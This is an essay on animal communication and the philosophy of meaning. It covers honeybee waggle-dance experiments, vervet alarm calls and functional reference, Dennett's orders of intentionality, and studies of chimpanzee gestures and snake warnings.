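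Sherman and Visscher (2002), in *Honeybee colonies achieve fitness through dancing*, compared the weight gained by colonies under the two kinds of light. They swapped the treatments periodically so that differences between colonies would not distort the result. According to Innovations Report's *UC Riverside entomologists report bee-dancing brings more food to honeybee colonies*, colonies with oriented dances collected more food overall, but the effect was strong in winter, weak in summer and absent in autumn.

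The dance's benefit also depends on habitat. In 2004 Dornhaus and Chittka reported that disorienting the dances greatly reduced foraging success in an Asian tropical forest but made no significant difference in two temperate habitats. In temperate farmland, *Combined effects of waggle dance communication and landscape heterogeneity* (2017) found that colonies with oriented dances took in no more nectar than colonies with disoriented dances. The disoriented colonies did collect 40% less pollen, although their horizontal combs may have contributed.

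I'Anson Price and colleagues (2019), in *Honeybees forage more successfully by reducing their reliance on social information*, even found that the directions did harm. The colonies with disoriented dances foraged more successfully and, according to Mainz University's *Honeybees' waggle dance no longer useful in some cultivated landscapes* (2019), produced 29 percent more honey over the 18 days that each treatment lasted. The university explains that foragers can remember a good site for days and usually live for about 18 days after they start foraging, so in a shorter trial they could have kept using what they had learned from earlier dances.

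This is probably because waiting for directions takes time. Bees in the disoriented colonies gradually lost interest in dancers and went out to search on their own, on flights that lasted eight minutes longer. Searching alone may be the better policy where flowers are sparse and scattered, and the researchers suggest that people may have created environments to which the dance is poorly adapted. The bees could have learned that following dances did not lead to food without working out that the dancers were misinformed.

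Schürch and Grüter (2014), in *Dancing Bees Improve Colony Foraging Success as Long-Term Benefits Outweigh Short-Term Costs*, simulated colonies switched back and forth between oriented and disoriented dances. Recruits keep visiting a good site after the switch, so a disoriented colony can go on benefiting from earlier directions, which makes the dance look less useful than it is. Sherman and Visscher's design has this weakness, so their autumn result may understate the benefit. The 18-day trial is much less affected. However, the simulations showed a benefit in almost all conditions, so the harm in that trial may be specific to its surroundings.

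These experiments also measure only the value of the directions, because a disoriented dancer still brings home the scent of flowers and may still prompt other bees to go out. Hive weight also does not capture every effect. Donaldson-Matasci and Dornhaus (2014), in *Dance Communication Affects Consistency, but Not Breadth, of Resource Use*, impaired communication in five habitats and found no change in the number or diversity of pollen types that colonies collected each day. But the colonies with impaired communication brought in rare and novel types more often, instead of returning consistently to similar ones.

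In the colonies that could use the code, the mapping stayed the same throughout. A waggle run at 45° to the right of the lamp indicated food 45° to the right of the sun both in winter, when the directions were worth a good deal, and in autumn, when they seemed to be worth nothing. Teleosemantics derives content from benefit, but it can explain this because the benefits that count are the past ones that led selection to preserve the dance, and a bad autumn does not change those. Functional content, as Shea and colleagues define it, has to be calculated from payoffs over a longer period, because the dance might have no functional content if we used autumn's payoffs alone.

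### Nectar, flowers or "fly there"

The mapping rule specifies a place, but not what the dance indicates is there. The follower's response evolved because flying the indicated course led bees to flowers, where they collected nectar that fed the colony. The dance could therefore mean that the place has flowers, nectar, or nourishment. It could also be an instruction to fly there. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem.

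A dance that directs bees to a bare field is false whether it means nourishment, nectar or flowers. If it directs them to a meadow where other bees have drained every flower, it is true if it means flowers but false if it means nectar. Many experimenters train bees to visit dishes of syrup, and if the dance means flowers, every dance for those dishes is false.

Millikan holds that animal signals both describe a situation and direct a response to it, without separating the two as human language can. This fits the waggle dance, though the descriptive part explains more of what followers do. They can ignore a dance or combine it with what they remember, which would be odd if it were only a command.

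It is harder to say whether the dance signals nectar or nourishment. Withrington argues that if benefit alone fixes a signal's content, that content tends to be whatever ultimately made the response useful, rather than what biologists say the signal means. Marmosets, for example, give one call only when they see insects, and those that hear it search for insects. Biologists say the call signals insect food, but insects matter to marmosets as a source of protein, so on a purely benefit-based theory the call should mean protein. Spix's disc-winged bats call from inside the rolled leaves where they roost. Biologists say these calls give the location of the roost, but roosts are useful partly because they protect bats from predators, so on the same theory the calls should mean something like "safe place here".

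Millikan later added that a signal can represent only what its producer is sensitive to. Withrington replies that Millikan's "sensitivity" is only correlation, which excludes too little. Every male goose whose courtship display led to offspring was fertile, so the display correlated with fertility in all the cases that mattered. Yet biologists take the display to mean that the male is ready to mate, and an infertile male may well perform it too.

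Withrington's own proposal is a hybrid that adds a requirement about what causes the signal. A signal represents the condition that matters most to the receiver's success, out of those that normally cause the sender to produce it. Marmosets call because they see insects, not because the insects contain protein. Bats call because they are inside a leaf, not because predators are absent. The hybrid therefore assigns the same contents as the biologists do in both cases.

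This depends on being able to say which of a thing's properties are causes. In a much-discussed case, a frog snaps at a passing fly. Withrington holds that the frog's perceptual state represents a fly but not something nutritious. The fly's physiology produces the movement that the frog detects, whereas a frog will starve surrounded by food that stays still. But the frog will also snap at any small moving object, so it seems no more sensitive to flies as such than to nutrition as such. Withrington answers that flies caused the movement on the occasions that mattered for selection. But the muscles that moved those flies were also part of what made them nutritious.

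Withrington does not discuss bees, but bees raise less of a problem here because they can taste the sugar that makes nectar worth collecting, and its concentration affects how they dance. If we apply the hybrid to them, "nectar" therefore seems a better reading of the dance than "flowers", and dances for dishes of syrup can be true, at least if syrup counts as nectar. Bees also dance for pollen, so the full content would have to be "nectar or pollen", which the hybrid allows.

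Biologists' descriptions settle the matter less clearly for the dance than for the marmosets' call. *The Scent of the Waggle Dance* (2007) describes followers as learning the location and richness of a food source, but also says that the dance directs foragers towards flowers that produce nectar and pollen. Flowers and food are nearly always in the same place, so biologists can use either description, and the bees' behaviour in the field rarely shows which is right.

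## Vervet monkeys' alarm calls

Bees can use the waggle dance without representing one another's minds. Monkeys are more likely to represent each other's minds, since they recognise one another individually and keep track of who ranks above whom. A monkey that calls when it sees a leopard might want the others to know about the leopard. The best-known case is the vervet monkey of eastern and southern Africa. In 1967 Tom Struhsaker reported that vervets give different alarm calls to leopards, eagles and snakes.

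### The playback experiments

When a vervet barks at a leopard and the others run up trees, they may be responding to the bark or to the leopard. To find out which, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler hid a loudspeaker near wild vervets in Amboseli, Kenya, and played recorded alarm calls when no predator was around. *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980) reports that leopard alarms made the monkeys run into trees, eagle alarms made them look up and snake alarms made them look down.

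Ducheminsky (2013), in *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, describes how researchers played the calls from a loudspeaker about 15 metres from the monkeys. They waited until they could film at least five monkeys, then scored what each did in the ten seconds after the call. The volume of the call made no difference. The responses were less uniform than textbooks suggest, because monkeys often looked towards the loudspeaker or scanned their surroundings, and some did things that would not have helped against the predator in question. The argument rested on the statistical finding that monkeys were more likely to make the right escape after the matching call.

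The right escape also depended on where a monkey was. *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication* (Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues, 2010) reports that after an eagle alarm, monkeys on the ground looked up or ran into a bush. Monkeys in a tree looked up or ran down into a bush, and those already in a bush usually did nothing. The call therefore does not trigger a single fixed movement.

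Young vervets give alarm calls to more things than adults do. Fischer (2020), in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, recounts that infants gave eagle alarms to a wide range of birds and even to falling leaves, juveniles to several species of raptor, and adults almost exclusively to the martial eagle, the most dangerous raptor. Adults do not call at leaves, so infants cannot have copied this from them.

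### Functional reference and its two tests

These results invited comparison with words. But it became clear that monkeys do not use calls as people use names, and in 1992 Marler and colleagues introduced the more cautious term "functional reference". A call has functional reference if it passes two tests:

1. Callers typically give it for one kind of thing, such as an eagle.
2. The call brings about the fitting response by itself, even when that thing is absent.

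Neither test concerns anyone's mind. A smoke detector passes both if it sounds only when there is smoke and the sound makes people leave the building.

Vervets now do worse on the first test than they once seemed to. Fischer reports that a statistical classifier assigned 98.7% of females' alarm calls to the right kind of predator. When she and her colleagues added similar-sounding calls from fights, the average fell to 71.4%, mainly because the classifier confused eagle alarms with aggressive calls. Males give their "leopard" bark in fights too. For *Loud Call Production in Male Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) Varies with Season* (2025), Schad, Dongre and colleagues recorded 886 bouts of barking in six South African groups over two years. Observers could not identify the cause of most bouts, though they may have missed some predators. The highest-ranking males were especially likely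 to bark, so the bark may also advertise a male's strength.

The second test has produced mixed results as well. Ducheminsky recorded how South African vervets first reacted to natural alarm calls and to 62 playbacks:

| First response | Natural calls | Playbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Escape that suited the predator | 17 | 22 |
| Escape that did not suit it | 15 | 18 |
| Looking towards the sound | 65 | 94 |
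| No visible reaction | 39 | 20 |

The South African study differed from the Amboseli study in that its groups were larger and more spread out, its playbacks came from an average of 32 metres away, and it included no snake calls. Monkeys closer to the sound were more likely to take some kind of evasive action, and a cluster of nine once responded exactly as the textbooks describe. Distance may therefore explain why so few monkeys fled, but it does not explain why those that did chose the wrong escape almost as often as the right one.

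Vervets can respond differently to the same call depending on context. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played a male's barks to eight females. Each female heard a bark once while her group was clashing with neighbours and she was taking no part, and once when there was no clash. The females looked towards the loudspeaker for longer and were more vigilant when there was no clash to explain the bark. Whether the male had originally barked at a predator or at neighbours made no significant difference. The sample is small, both recordings came from the same male, and the paper is inconsistent about which situation produced startles. Still, the females seem to have treated the bark as one piece of evidence among others.

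Brandon Wheeler and Fischer concluded in 2012 that functional reference had "outlived its usefulness". Researchers still use the concept, for instance in *Evidence for Semantic Communication in Alarm Calls of Wild Sichuan Snub-Nosed Monkeys*. Snowdon, though, finds clear predator-specific alarms in only a few species besides vervets. Fischer objects that monkeys respond to many kinds of sounds by working out what usually goes with them. In her view, alarm calls have natural meaning, in the loose sense in which smoke indicates fire.

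An experiment with a drone supports her. Fischer's team flew it over West African green monkeys, which are close relatives of vervets. The team had never heard these monkeys give alarm calls to birds of prey, but their calls to the drone were very like the vervets' eagle alarms. The two species separated about two million years ago, so the link between a threat from the air and this call seems to be largely inborn. The monkeys did, however, learn quickly what the drone's sound indicated. When the researchers played it over the following days, the monkeys scanned the sky.

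### What the caller might want

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described five ways to interpret a leopard alarm. He imagined that a vervet named Tom gives the call and another, Sam, hears it.

| Order of intentionality | Tom's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Zero | Tom wants nothing from Sam. Leopards cause a particular kind of fear in him, and the fear makes him bark. |
| First | Tom wants Sam to run into the trees. |
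| Second | Tom wants Sam to believe that there is a leopard. |
| Third | Tom wants Sam to believe that Tom wants him to run into the trees. |
| Fourth | Tom wants Sam to recognise that Tom wants him to believe that there is a leopard. |

Tom has something like Grice's combination of an intended response and an intended recognition only in the fourth interpretation. But Tom will bark in all five when he sees a leopard and Sam is nearby, so observers need less ordinary situations to tell the interpretations apart.

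If the bark is just a symptom of fear, Tom should bark even when nobody can hear him. But Dennett cited an observation that a vervet travelling alone climbs a tree silently when it sees a leopard. In experiments with captive vervets, Cheney and Seyfarth also found that females called more when they were with their own young than with unrelated juveniles. This fits either a first-order desire to make the young run or a reflex that fires only when a leopard and the right company are both present. A honeybee's waggle dance also depends on its audience, though the dancer apparently doesn't want to affect her followers' minds.

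On the first-order interpretation, Tom only wants Sam in the trees and should stop calling once Sam is there, whether or not Sam knows why, while on the second-order interpretation he wants Sam to know about the leopard and should stop once Sam has seen it. Cheney and Seyfarth noted that vervets often keep calling long after the whole group has seen the predator, which is hard to explain if they are trying to inform each other. Schad and colleagues mention another reason to keep calling, since barking may persuade an ambush hunter to leave by revealing that the monkeys have seen it.

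False alarms look like better evidence of second-order intentions, but they may not require them. Dennett reported that a vervet whose group was losing a territorial fight gave a leopard alarm when there was no leopard. Both sides ran for the trees, and the losing group recovered its ground. Researchers now know that males bark in fights between groups as well as at predators, so the call may have been a normal part of fighting rather than a clever lie. Even if the caller meant to clear the field, he needed only to want the others to run.

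Another of Cheney and Seyfarth's stories counts against a second-order interpretation. A low-ranking male called Kitui gave leopard alarms when a strange male tried to join his group, which kept the stranger in his tree. But Kitui then climbed down and walked across open ground towards him, still giving the alarm. If Kitui had been trying to make the stranger believe a leopard was nearby, and had understood what that belief involves, he would have stayed in his own tree.

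For the third- and fourth-order interpretations to be right, Tom would have to care how Sam took the call. For instance, he might act differently when Sam only overheard him than when Sam understood that the call was for him. Nothing known about vervets requires us to assume that they care about this.

### Whether mothers warn ignorant offspring

In 1990 Cheney and Seyfarth published a direct test of the second-order interpretation, using captive rhesus and Japanese macaques. A mother saw either food or a frightening human with a net. Her offspring either sat beside her and saw it too, or sat behind a barrier that blocked its view. The offspring then entered the area with the food or the danger. A mother who knew that her offspring was ignorant and wanted to inform it should have called more when its view had been blocked. The mothers behaved the same in both conditions.

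Macaques may still be able to represent ignorance. A mother might recognise it and not act, or might not find a technician with a net alarming enough. However, the experiment varies only what the offspring knows, and holds constant the real danger and the kinship that usually make a caller's behaviour look informative. A caller that was merely frightened, or had a first-order desire to make the young animal run, could act the same way in both conditions. The result therefore removes a reason to attribute second-order intentions to macaques and makes such intentions doubtful in vervets, though later field experiments suggest that chimpanzees are more sensitive to what others know.

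### Influence or information

If callers are not trying to inform anyone, perhaps biologists can explain calls without mentioning information. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed this in 1978, and thought it "probably better to abandon the concept of information transfer altogether". They defined communication as occurring when a sender does something that selection seems to have designed to influence the receiver's senses, so that the receiver's behaviour changes to the sender's advantage (reproduced in Billings and Blumstein, 2019). The definition does not mention any advantage to the receiver.

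In 1984 they gave receivers a larger role in their account, arguing that as senders evolve to manipulate, receivers evolve to be "mind-readers" who predict what senders will do next. A dog that retreats from another's bared teeth is a mind-reader in this sense, even if it has no idea that other dogs have minds.

Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan renewed the criticism in 2009. They argued that many calls act directly on a listener's nervous system through abrupt onsets and harsh, irregular sounds. An infant monkey being weaned cannot force its mother to nurse it, but it can cry until the noise becomes very unpleasant. In *Redefining animal signaling*, Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010) add that the standard definition of a signal, as something specialised for transmitting encoded information, is a metaphor and leaves "information" and "encoded" undefined.

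Ducheminsky's playbacks offer some support. Monkeys startled in 76.6% of their first responses to vervet alarm calls, so the calls clearly act on listeners quickly and involuntarily. But his control sounds, which included shouts and the barks of baboons and antelopes, never caused a startle, though he had expected some of them to because they share acoustic features with vervet alarms. So harshness alone does not explain the effect. Owren and Rendall can answer that listeners have been conditioned to associate vervet alarms with danger, but conditioning works only if the alarms predict danger, which is what their opponents mean when they say the alarms carry information.

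Seyfarth and colleagues make the same point by asking why selection would preserve a response that benefits only the sender. If deep croaks made male frogs retreat but did not predict how well the croaker could fight, frogs that ignored the croaks would do better, and the response would disappear. Even the weaning example is weaker than it looks, since mothers eventually stop giving in.

They also cite an experiment in which the sound alone cannot explain the response. Diana monkeys, a West African species, normally give leopard alarms when they hear a leopard growl. They don't if they have just heard another Diana monkey's leopard alarm from the same place, but they do if they have heard an eagle alarm. The growl and the leopard alarm sound nothing alike, but both indicate a leopard.

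Scarantino agrees with each side in part. In *Animal Signals Carry Information Without Encoding It*, he accepts that animals do not encode messages for receivers to decode, but argues that signals can carry information without encoding it. His alternative, summarized in the title of another paper, *Animal communication as information-mediated influence*, is that senders influence receivers by means of information.

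The dispute matters for the distinction between meaning and value. An influence account explains a signal by its effect on receivers and how that effect benefits the sender, which is the signal's value to the sender. But suppose a vervet barks twice in one morning, once at a leopard and once at a swaying branch, and its companions run up the trees both times. The barks have the same effect, and the second is false only because there was no leopard. Wasted energy cannot be what makes a bark false, though an influence theorist could reply that it is, because the first bark also made the others waste energy if the leopard had just eaten and was not hunting.

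A theorist who appeals only to information faces a different problem. A bark also carries information about the caller's sex and perhaps his rank, so the theorist still has to say which information explains the response.

### Meaning without a message

In *Animals in translation*, Font and Carazo (2010) try to accommodate both sides by separating the sender from the receiver. They start from W. John Smith's distinction between "message", the information that a sender encodes in a signal, and "meaning", what a receiver gets from the signal and its context. They think that animal signals have meaning but probably no message. Senders signal because of the effects on receivers, and receivers respond because they get useful information, which senders need not intend to provide.

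They illustrate this with rival lizards that turn sideways and flatten their bodies, which makes them look larger. The first lizards to do this may have intimidated rivals that followed a rule such as "bigger is more dangerous". Once every lizard does it, apparent size is again a good guide to real size. Flattening also seems to make breathing harder, so a rival may be able to judge a lizard's stamina from how long it stays flat. A lizard never needs to want its rival to know its size.

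Font and Carazo use "functional information" to mean the part of a signal's information that makes responding worthwhile. It consists of the facts about the sender or surroundings that correlate with the signal's design and explain why the response evolved or persists. A vervet's bark may also reveal the caller's sex, but this isn't functional information in their sense because it doesn't explain why other vervets run up trees.

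Font and Carazo's definition of meaning covers signals but not cues, so it excludes footprints and the drone's noise, even though a receiver can learn something from them. A signal requires a history of selection on the sender's side, but the sender need not have a thought to convey. On this view, meaning depends on only the receiver's psychology but on the evolution of both sender and receiver. This is coherent as long as "meaning" is not Grice's speaker meaning.

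The claim that there is no message is harder to defend. Font and Carazo say that senders do not aim to share information, even in the evolutionary sense. That may be true of the lizards, whose interests conflict, but it is doubtful for a mother vervet. Her alarm helps her offspring because it sends them up a tree when there is a leopard. If she barked at random, they would waste time in trees or learn to ignore her. Selection should therefore favour mothers whose barks coincide with leopards, perhaps because this lets their offspring climb when they need to. She may have no intention to inform, but she still sends a message if that requires only that selection shaped her calling to keep others informed.

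If a signal's meaning is what its receiver learns from it, the same bark also has several meanings. Another vervet may learn that there is a leopard, a rival male may learn that the caller is strong, and the leopard may learn that the monkeys have seen it. The bark can have all these meanings at once, so any question about what it means has to specify the receiver.

Font and Carazo's definition of a signal also has difficulty with falsehood. Bolas spiders release a chemical like the scent of female moths, and male moths that follow it get eaten. The definition deliberately excludes the spider's scent because it makes no functional information available, though Font and Carazo still want biologists to study such cases as part of the system that honest signals sustain. To call the spider's scent false, they would need to give it the content that a female is there, which explains why males follow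 the scent in general. Teleosemantics can assign it that content.

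## Great apes: gestures, warnings and pointing

Vervets often keep barking after the whole group has seen the leopard, so it is hard to tell what a caller wants, or whether it wants anything. The question is easier to investigate in great apes because of how they gesture. A chimpanzee may scratch itself loudly in front of a companion and stop once the companion begins to groom it. If it stopped because it got what it wanted, observers can infer from the companion's response that it wanted to be groomed.

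### Finding out what a gesture means

Hobaiter and Byrne (2014), in *The Meanings of Chimpanzee Gestures*, applied this idea to the Sonso community, a group of wild chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest. They filmed gestures during three field periods between 2007 and 2009 and, according to the University of St Andrews' *All in hand* (2014), observed more than 80 chimpanzees. Their method has four steps:

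1. Count a movement as a gesture only if it is "mechanically ineffective", meaning that it does not bring about the result by force. Dragging another chimpanzee away is not a gesture, but a light push that prompts it to leave can be.
2. Keep only the gestures that show evidence of a goal.
3. Note what the recipient did before the signaller stopped gesturing.
4. If the signaller could plausibly have wanted this, record it as an "apparently satisfactory outcome". An attack may also put an end to a gesture, but the signaller presumably did not want one.

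For the second step, researchers look at how the animal behaves towards its audience. Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler (2017), in *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes*, mention two signs that psychologists and ape researchers have long used: the animal looks back and forth between its audience and the thing it is signalling about, and it persists until it reaches its apparent goal. They also describe experiments in which chimpanzees gestured more when a person with access to food faced them with open eyes, but called more when the person had turned away or closed their eyes.

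The second step matters because stopping alone is weak evidence of intention. A hungry newborn also stops crying once somebody feeds it, but few people would conclude that it cried to get fed. If there are other reasons to think an animal had a goal, the outcome shows which goal it was.

Researchers studying vervets identified an alarm call's meaning partly by how listeners typically respond. But *Great ape gestures* explains that a signal's effects are not enough to show what the signaller means, because some effects are unintended and others are deliberate rebuffs. If a chimpanzee asks for grooming and its companion walks off, the gesture has had an effect, but not the intended one, so the first chimpanzee will probably try again.

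Hobaiter and Byrne recorded 4,531 gestures in 3,419 bouts of communication, and 93% of the bouts ended in an apparently satisfactory outcome. Of the 19 kinds of outcome, 17 were requests for something to start or develop, such as "groom me" or "move closer", and the other two were "stop that" and "move away".

The chimpanzees used 66 types of gesture, which at first looked very ambiguous because each led to an average of 4.6 different outcomes. But most of the types also occurred in play, where a gesture may not have its normal meaning. Hobaiter and Byrne therefore left play out and analysed the 36 gestures for which they still had enough cases. Thirteen of these led to the same outcome at least 70% of the time, 11 did so between 50% and 70% of the time, and the other 12 remained ambiguous. All but one of the 36 had a distinctive pattern of outcomes. The figures for the hand fling below come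 from *Primate origins of discourse-managing gestures*, which reports 39 uses by five of the chimpanzees.

| Gesture | Outcomes that satisfied the signaller |
|---|---|
| Leaf clipping (noisily tearing up a leaf) | Sexual attention only |
| Big loud scratch | Mostly "groom me", sometimes "travel with me" |
| Hand fling | "Move away" (73%), "stop that" (27%) |
| Push | "Move away" and "stop that" |
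| Grab | "Stop that", "climb on me", "move away" and others |

Different chimpanzees mostly used the same gesture for the same purposes. In an analysis of 15 common gestures from 46 individuals, the signaller's identity made a significant difference for only two. Chimpanzees used many gestures for some outcomes and few for others. They asked for friendly contact by embracing, shaking hands or biting, but usually used one gesture to start grooming. Hobaiter and Byrne suggest that having several gestures is useful when the outcome needs negotiation. There is no single right way to answer a request for contact, and what the signaller wants may become clear only after more interaction.

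These results support the view that chimpanzees have first-order intentions, in which one animal wants another to do something. They can't show whether chimpanzees also have second-order intentions, because the method detects only requests. A chimpanzee that merely wanted a companion to know about a snake might be satisfied without the companion doing anything visible. So the fact that "there is a snake" isn't among the 19 outcomes is no evidence that chimpanzees never try to inform each other.

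A request also can't be false in the way that three rings on a half-empty bus can. The recipient grants it or doesn't, and a big loud scratch is still a request for grooming when everyone ignores it. A gesture's meaning doesn't depend on its value to the recipient either. A chimpanzee that moves away when another flings a hand at it may gain nothing except avoiding a fight.

### Intentional communication without mindreading

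In *Exorcising Grice's ghost*, Townsend, Koski and Byrne (2016) and 21 co-authors argue that first-order intentions are enough for intentional communication. They think that research on animals has suffered from the assumption that whoever communicates voluntarily must attribute mental states to others. They replace it with a series of requirements that researchers can test in any species, whether it gestures or calls. In Cognition and Culture's *Exit Ghost?*, the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin summarises these roughly as follows:

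1. The animal acts voluntarily and has a goal.
2. It pursues the goal by producing a signal, and takes account of whether its audience is paying attention.
3. The signal changes the audience's behaviour in a way that suits the goal.

Morin objects that these requirements are too easy to meet. An angler throws bait into the water and casts his lure only once the fish have gathered. A bullfighter waits until the bull is watching before he waves his cape to make it charge. Both act voluntarily, wait for their audience's attention, and get the behaviour they want, yet we would not normally say that the angler was communicating with the fish. Morin explains the difference by evolution. Nothing in a fish's brain evolved to respond to lures, and fish would do better to ignore them, whereas human brains probably did evolve to be receptive to words.

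Moore, one of the 21 co-authors, conceded in the comments that this was a good challenge. He thought the paper relied on the word "signal" to exclude such cases but never defined the word. Primatologists might say that a signal does not produce its result mechanically, as in Hobaiter and Byrne's first step. He thought this would exclude the fish, but it doesn't clearly exclude the cape, which moves the bull without touching it.

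Sperber and Wilson's stricter solution requires a communicator to intend to change somebody's mental states. Moore thinks this demands too much thought. Someone who shouts "Go away!" may intend only that the hearer go away and that he recognise this intention, without also thinking about giving him a belief. Moore tried out a compromise in which the shout has to work by changing the hearer's mental states, but the speaker need not think of it that way. He admitted that the bull would probably remain a borderline case, since it is unclear which of the changes the bullfighter causes in the bull help make it charge.

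Morin was not persuaded by the objection that communication would require too much thought. He replied that vision feels immediate even though the processes behind it are very complex, and that the same may be true of communication. Moore answered that he wasn't trying to do without mindreading altogether. He accepted that apes and infants can attribute goals to others, but he knew of no evidence that they can manage the four nested mental states that Sperber's account requires, and he noted that even ten-year-olds fail tests of these.

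Evolution doesn't seem to be the most important difference between the angler and a chimpanzee that asks for grooming, since a traveller who mimes a toothache is communicating even if nobody has seen that mime before. The angler's plan, like that of Grice's man with the handkerchief, depends on his intention not being recognised. The bullfighter's plan works whether or not the bull recognises his intention. The three requirements don't distinguish the angler or the bullfighter from someone who wants to be understood. To make that distinction, we have to ask Grice's question about the chimpanzee too: does it want its companion to recognise that it is asking?

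### Eye contact and overt intention

Scott-Phillips, in *Meaning in animal and human communication*, asks this question about Hobaiter and Byrne's work. He thinks that saying birdsong means "come mate with me", though natural, describes the song's function, which explains why it exists, whereas Grice was describing the intentions by which some communication works. An account of one does not settle the other. By contrast, *Bonobo and chimpanzee gestures overlap extensively in meaning* reports that bonobos use gestures to achieve at least 14 outcomes, and counts these as meanings, not just functions, because the bonobos produce the gestures intentionally. Scott-Phillips does not think this is enough, because the intention must also be overt.

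Moore published a reply defending meaning in apes, and Scott-Phillips (2015) answered it in *Meaning in great ape communication*. Both accept that meaning requires an overt intention, and both think the contrast between Mary pointing to her pale forehead and Mary pretending to be asleep captures what matters. They disagree about what would show that an ape's behavior is like Mary's pointing rather than her pretending.

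As Scott-Phillips presents it, Moore's argument starts from experiments with children. An adult does something with or without the eye contact that people use to show they are communicating, and the children treat the action as a message only when the adult makes its purpose overt. Psychologists generally accept such experiments, so Moore proposes that eye contact can also be a sign of overt intention in apes. Since apes often make eye contact before they gesture, he concludes that there are good grounds for thinking they mean something by their gestures.

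Scott-Phillips replies that people can use eye contact to make an intention overt, but don't always use it that way. A pedestrian about to cross the road may look a driver in the eye just to check that he has seen her, without telling him anything. People can also communicate overtly without eye contact, so eye contact is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. He says the same of pointing, and applies the argument to human infants as well as to apes.

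Eye contact may therefore be evidence without being proof. The pedestrian only checks whether somebody is looking, but chimpanzees also seem to try to get attention. Crockford and colleagues describe an experiment in which chimpanzees gave ordinary food grunts when there was only food, but attention-getting calls when a person stood beside it. On Moore's account, overt communication begins with an act like this, which gets the audience to attend to what comes next. However, the chimpanzees may simply have learned that a noise makes people turn round and that people who have turned round hand over food. They could want attention for their gesture without wanting anyone to recognise why they made it.

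Scott-Phillips therefore asks for an experiment in which apes have reason to signal openly in one condition and covertly in another. If they switched between the two to suit the condition, they would show that they grasp the difference. Young children have passed a test of this kind by hiding their help from an adult who did not want any. But that test depended on conversation and on the children's wish to help, so researchers would need a new design for apes.

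*Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) cites an experiment by Grueneisen and colleagues in which chimpanzees and bonobos adjusted how visible their actions were depending on whether a partner was cooperating or competing with them. This falls short of what Scott-Phillips wants, because the task involved no communication. Hiding what one is doing is simpler than giving someone information while hiding that one is giving it. To hide that it was informing a partner, an ape would have to want the partner to find some food, for example, and also have a reason to hide its help.

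Passing such a test would be strong evidence of overt intention, but failing it would prove less, because an ape might want others to recognise its requests and yet never have had a reason to disguise one. Scott-Phillips accepts that, until someone runs the experiment, researchers can only judge which view is more probable. He thinks that infants probably communicate in Grice's sense, since they grow into people who certainly do, and that other apes probably don't. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why apes hardly ever point for each other, why those with little human contact do badly when a person points out where food is hidden, and why apes have cultural traditions but nothing like a language. Those who agree with him still have to explain why some exchanges between apes look so much like ordinary human ones. The lack of a language seems the weakest of these considerations, because a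 language may require much besides overt intentions.

### Warnings about a snake

Scott-Phillips also wrote that no experiment had shown non-human primates trying to change what others think, rather than what others do. The best evidence against him comes from chimpanzees that find a snake. Gaboon and rhinoceros vipers lie camouflaged on the forest floor and mainly endanger animals that have not noticed them. A chimpanzee that sees one often gives a quiet call, the "alert hoo".

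In *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger*, Crockford, Wittig and colleagues (2012) placed a model viper in the path of wild chimpanzees and observed 33 individuals. The chimpanzees were more likely to call if their companions had not seen the snake or had not been present when others called. A caller's own arousal and the risk to its companions affected how fast it called, but did not significantly explain whether it called. Fear alone therefore does not seem to explain the result.

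But chimpanzees that have not seen a snake also behave differently from those that have. The ones that have not seen it may walk towards it, and a caller could respond to that without any idea of what they know. In 2017 Crockford and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation in two ways.

First, they reanalysed the earlier trials for a behaviour they call marking. A chimpanzee marks a snake by moving to a place from which it can see both the snake and a companion, then looking back and forth between them. Marking occurred in 14 of the 37 trials, which involved 22 chimpanzees. Chimpanzees were more likely to mark when their companions had not seen the snake and when the companions included a close associate. Whether the companions were approaching the snake made no significant difference.

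The timing is more informative. The chimpanzees marked for an average of 55 seconds before a companion saw the snake and 15 seconds afterwards. In all 14 trials they stopped only after the companion had seen it, and they stopped as the companion was leaving in only two. Unlike vervets that keep barking at a leopard everyone has seen, these chimpanzees behaved as if they wanted their companions to know about the danger and not just to move away.

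The trials also suggest that the warnings have value for the chimpanzee that receives them. When the first chimpanzee gave no signal, its companion passed within a metre of the snake in 6 of 15 trials, apparently without noticing it. This never happened in the 22 trials with a signal. The companion approached cautiously in 10 of 12 trials when the first chimpanzee both called and marked, compared with 2 of 8 when it only called, probably because a call warns of a danger nearby and the caller's gaze shows where it is. The chimpanzees chose when to signal, so other differences between the trials may explain some of these results.

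In the second experiment, Crockford and colleagues removed the companion. As a chimpanzee walked along a path, a hidden loudspeaker played the call of another member of its group. The call was either an alert hoo, which suggested that the other chimpanzee knew about a snake, or a similar-sounding "rest hoo", which has nothing to do with danger. The chimpanzee came upon a model viper about 26 seconds later, on average. The experiment included 10 chimpanzees and 21 trials.

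After a rest hoo, the chimpanzees gave more alert hoos, marked more towards the loudspeaker and kept looking in its direction. After an alert hoo, they soon lost interest in it. We calculate from the published model that the number of calls plus one (an adjustment for trials without calls) was about 1.75 times as high after a rest hoo as after an alert hoo. The model's predictors, of which the type of hoo was the main one, accounted for 16% of the variation. The difference in whether a chimpanzee called at all was less clear (p = 0.08).

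No companion was present, so the chimpanzees cannot have been responding to what a companion was doing when they found the snake. The playbacks also held the supposed companion's identity constant. Another possibility is that a chimpanzee that has just heard an alarm is less startled by a snake, which would explain why it calls less. But a more startled animal should also call sooner and faster, and the calls came more slowly after rest hoos. Crockford and colleagues suggest that the callers paused to listen for the other chimpanzee. The comparison of calling speed rests on very little data, because only trials with calls could contribute to it.

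Crockford and colleagues concede that two other explanations are possible. The chimpanzees could have learned associations between snakes and how others behave. Or they could have assumed that any companion that had not reacted to a snake was in danger, without thinking about what it knew. The second is hard to exclude because a hidden viper is dangerous to a chimpanzee only until the chimpanzee notices it. A signaller that cares only about a companion's safety would therefore stop signalling at the same time as one that cares about the companion's knowledge. Cheney and Seyfarth's macaque experiment avoided this problem by holding the danger constant, but it found no effect of ignorance.

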